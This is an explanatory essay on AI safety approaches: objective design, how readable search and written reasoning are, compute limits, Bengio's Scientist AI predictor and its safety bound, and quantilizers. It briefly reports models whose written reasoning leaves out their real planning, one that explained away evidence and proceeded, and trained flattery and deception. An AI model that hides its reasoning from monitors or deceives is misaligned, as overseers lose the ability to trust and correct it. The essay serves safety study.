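A system that searches depends heavily on its objective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market. If its objective ignores market crashes and a crash would be profitable, the agent has no reason to avoid one. Writing a complete objective is like writing a law without loopholes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define moral behaviour without listing every case.

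An explicit objective has the advantage that people can correct it in one place. Adding a large penalty for crashes would affect all the agent's later decisions, provided the agent can predict crashes.

With a trained policy, people have to get the data right as well as the rewards, as DragonGod notes in a table in Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation". The data can help by conveying things that nobody knows how to write down. A network trained on the records of careful traders may learn to avoid reckless trades without anyone defining "reckless". But it may also learn the traders' bad habits, and even a correct reward doesn't determine which goal the policy will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Correcting a mistake usually takes more training and then new tests, because training on one subject can change behaviour on others.

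### How much can people read?

A search leaves a record, so a chess program can show the line of play it scores highest, the score itself and the alternatives it rejected. But people read only a tiny part of such records, since nobody can go through the 11 billion positions that Stockfish examined in the fortress game. In a hybrid system, the scores also come from a network, and how the network produces them is hard to work out.

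Written reasoning gives people something similar for language models, but it can leave out important reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, planned its rhyme in its activations, not in its text. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 more evidence that its target was real, the model wrote about this possibility far more often but went ahead just as often as before. Monitoring the text for this kind of doubt would have helped very little in predicting what the model would do next.

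The written reasoning was still useful, because it helped Anthropic work out that the model had been explaining away the evidence. A policy that acts in a single pass produces no such text, so researchers have to use tests, probes and activation patching to find out why it acted as it did. Researchers have learned a good deal this way about a Sokoban network with 1.29 million weights, but large language models are many thousands of times larger. Of the four comparisons, this one favours the trained policy least.

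### Control by limiting compute

An operator can weaken a searching system by giving it less time. AlphaZero loses almost 700 Elo points without its search, but limiting search can't weaken it further because the remaining skill is in the network. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network doesn't search, so an operator could shut it down but couldn't weaken it by reducing its thinking time.

Language models fall in between. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models had a much shorter time horizon when given a small token budget, but even then they could usually do tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

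Limits on search compute also become less effective as training improves. With more training, Jones's Hex networks needed far less search to play equally well. A limit that constrains one generation of models may barely constrain the next. Training moves the heavy computation to before release, so a regulator who wants to limit capability through compute has to monitor training as well as use.

A one-pass policy is less sensitive than a system that searches to a failed limit on computing power. If someone steals a chess engine that searches and runs it on a huge computer, it plays better. The same computer can run a one-pass policy faster, or run more copies of it, but each copy will choose the same moves as before.

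### Scientist AI: a network that predicts instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI uses amortization for safety in a different way. They want to build a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could help researchers or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's dangerous actions. LawZero is developing the idea, and its *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the effects of its answers, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

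The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data D, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and ℓ(T) is the length of theory T in bits. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is.

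Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally well. One gives an action a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the other gives it 41%. The average is 21%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% blocks the action. A system that used only the first theory would allow it. If the second theory took three more bits to state, its weight would fall to a ninth of the total, but the average would be 5.4%, so the guardrail would still block the action.

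No computer can add up all possible theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the result, which is called amortized inference. The world model can generate as many practice cases as the developer has compute for, and the training objective has a single best solution, the exact probability. The accuracy of the network's calculations is therefore limited by compute, not by the supply of human answers, although better real data would still improve the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code even though strong play takes a large network.

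At the exact solution, every question has one correct probability, so the network could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. This is the main safety guarantee in the 2025 proposal, and it holds only in the limit of unlimited compute. Bengio and colleagues contrast this proposal with current language models, in which they see deceptive behaviour increasing with scale.

Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because of what its network has learned to compute, not because its capabilities stay fixed. Its designers want it to improve with more compute, including during use, when it can write explanations and use them to refine its estimates.

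### Does the guarantee hold for a real network?

Real networks never reach the exact solution. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore offer a bound for imperfect ones:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of serious harm stays above a chosen threshold even with a guardrail in place. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized networks at any one level of training loss, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

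Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require the predictor to make coordinated mistakes, underestimating the danger of many related actions, and very few random networks would do this. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This restriction goes further than Drexler's separation of learning from task performance, since it also forbids choosing between versions of the predictor by their effects after release. The training data must also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human goals and lies instead of imitating them.

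The bound is only as strong as the case for these two numbers, and nobody has measured them for a large system. Bengio and colleagues also specify what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. That case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

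Honest mistakes could be serious, because if the search for good theories misses the one that would have revealed a danger, the average over the theories it did find will look reassuring. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare this search to that of a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter, who may miss a higher peak however much ground they cover. They suggest starting with all the theories that human scientists have proposed. They also acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

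A system with no hidden goal can also affect the world through its predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that an answer helps cause events once somebody acts on it. Suppose customers will empty a bank if the system predicts its collapse, but leave their money there if it predicts survival. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, or having ordinary, inspectable software choose between the answers that would come true. The lattice-theory paper instead proposes reporting a set of answers.

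Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using another copy of the predictor to block harmful answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that building one such system would suggest that more could exist.

The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports two further criticisms, that the approach would be less sound in practice and that it might arrive too late to matter. He says the biggest practical objection used to be that people want agents. Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. However, the 2026 bound covers only the predictor, and the safety of agents built on it remains a separate problem.

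### Quantilizers: a limit on departures from a base policy

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented in 2016, lets a system optimize but limits how far it can depart from a trusted policy. Let γ be a base distribution over actions, such as how often a person would choose each one. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of γ, and picks one of these at random in proportion to γ. Ignoring ties at the cutoff, the probability of action a is

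$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose one in a million of a human trader's decisions causes a crash that costs 10 million dollars, so the expected cost is 10 dollars per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer, which chooses from the highest-scoring 10% of the trader's actions, has an expected cost of at most 100 dollars per decision, and a 0.01-quantilizer has one of at most 1,000 dollars. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action could cause the crash every time if an error gave the action that causes it the highest score.

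The bound is attractive mainly because the designer doesn't need to know what the harms are. It covers crashes even if nobody thought to include them in the utility function. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this strategy in practice, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

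A quantilizer needn't be amortized. When asked where amortized optimization lies between a quantilizer and a full optimizer, DragonGod replied that amortization is a separate dimension. In practice, a trained network could supply the base distribution γ, and a search could rank actions drawn from it. The network's familiar behaviour would then limit the search. The network could also be trained to imitate the quantilizer's choices.

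*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores, lists the states where the observed reward is high enough, and picks one at random. If 1,000 states qualify and one has a false reward, the agent ends up there one time in 1,000. An agent that seeks the highest reward would choose that state every time if its false reward were the largest. The method works well only when corrupted states are rare.

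The bound also gives little protection if the base policy γ is itself harmful. If γ comes from internet text, it includes fraud and threats, and a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm can be up to ten times that of γ. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limits multiply across choices, as they do with best-of-n selection at every step of an answer, so a 0.1-quantilizer can make a plan of ten choices up to ten billion times as likely as it is under γ. Quantilizers are also less useful for very hard problems. If a person would find a solution only once in a trillion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will almost never find it either.

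*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing look risky. The paper proves that the agent's optimizing policy won't trigger any given event with a simple enough description before a mentor has. Over time, the agent also performs, on average, at least about as well as the best mentor. The proofs concern an idealized agent that reasons over a universal set of hypotheses, and finding a version that a real computer could run remains future work.
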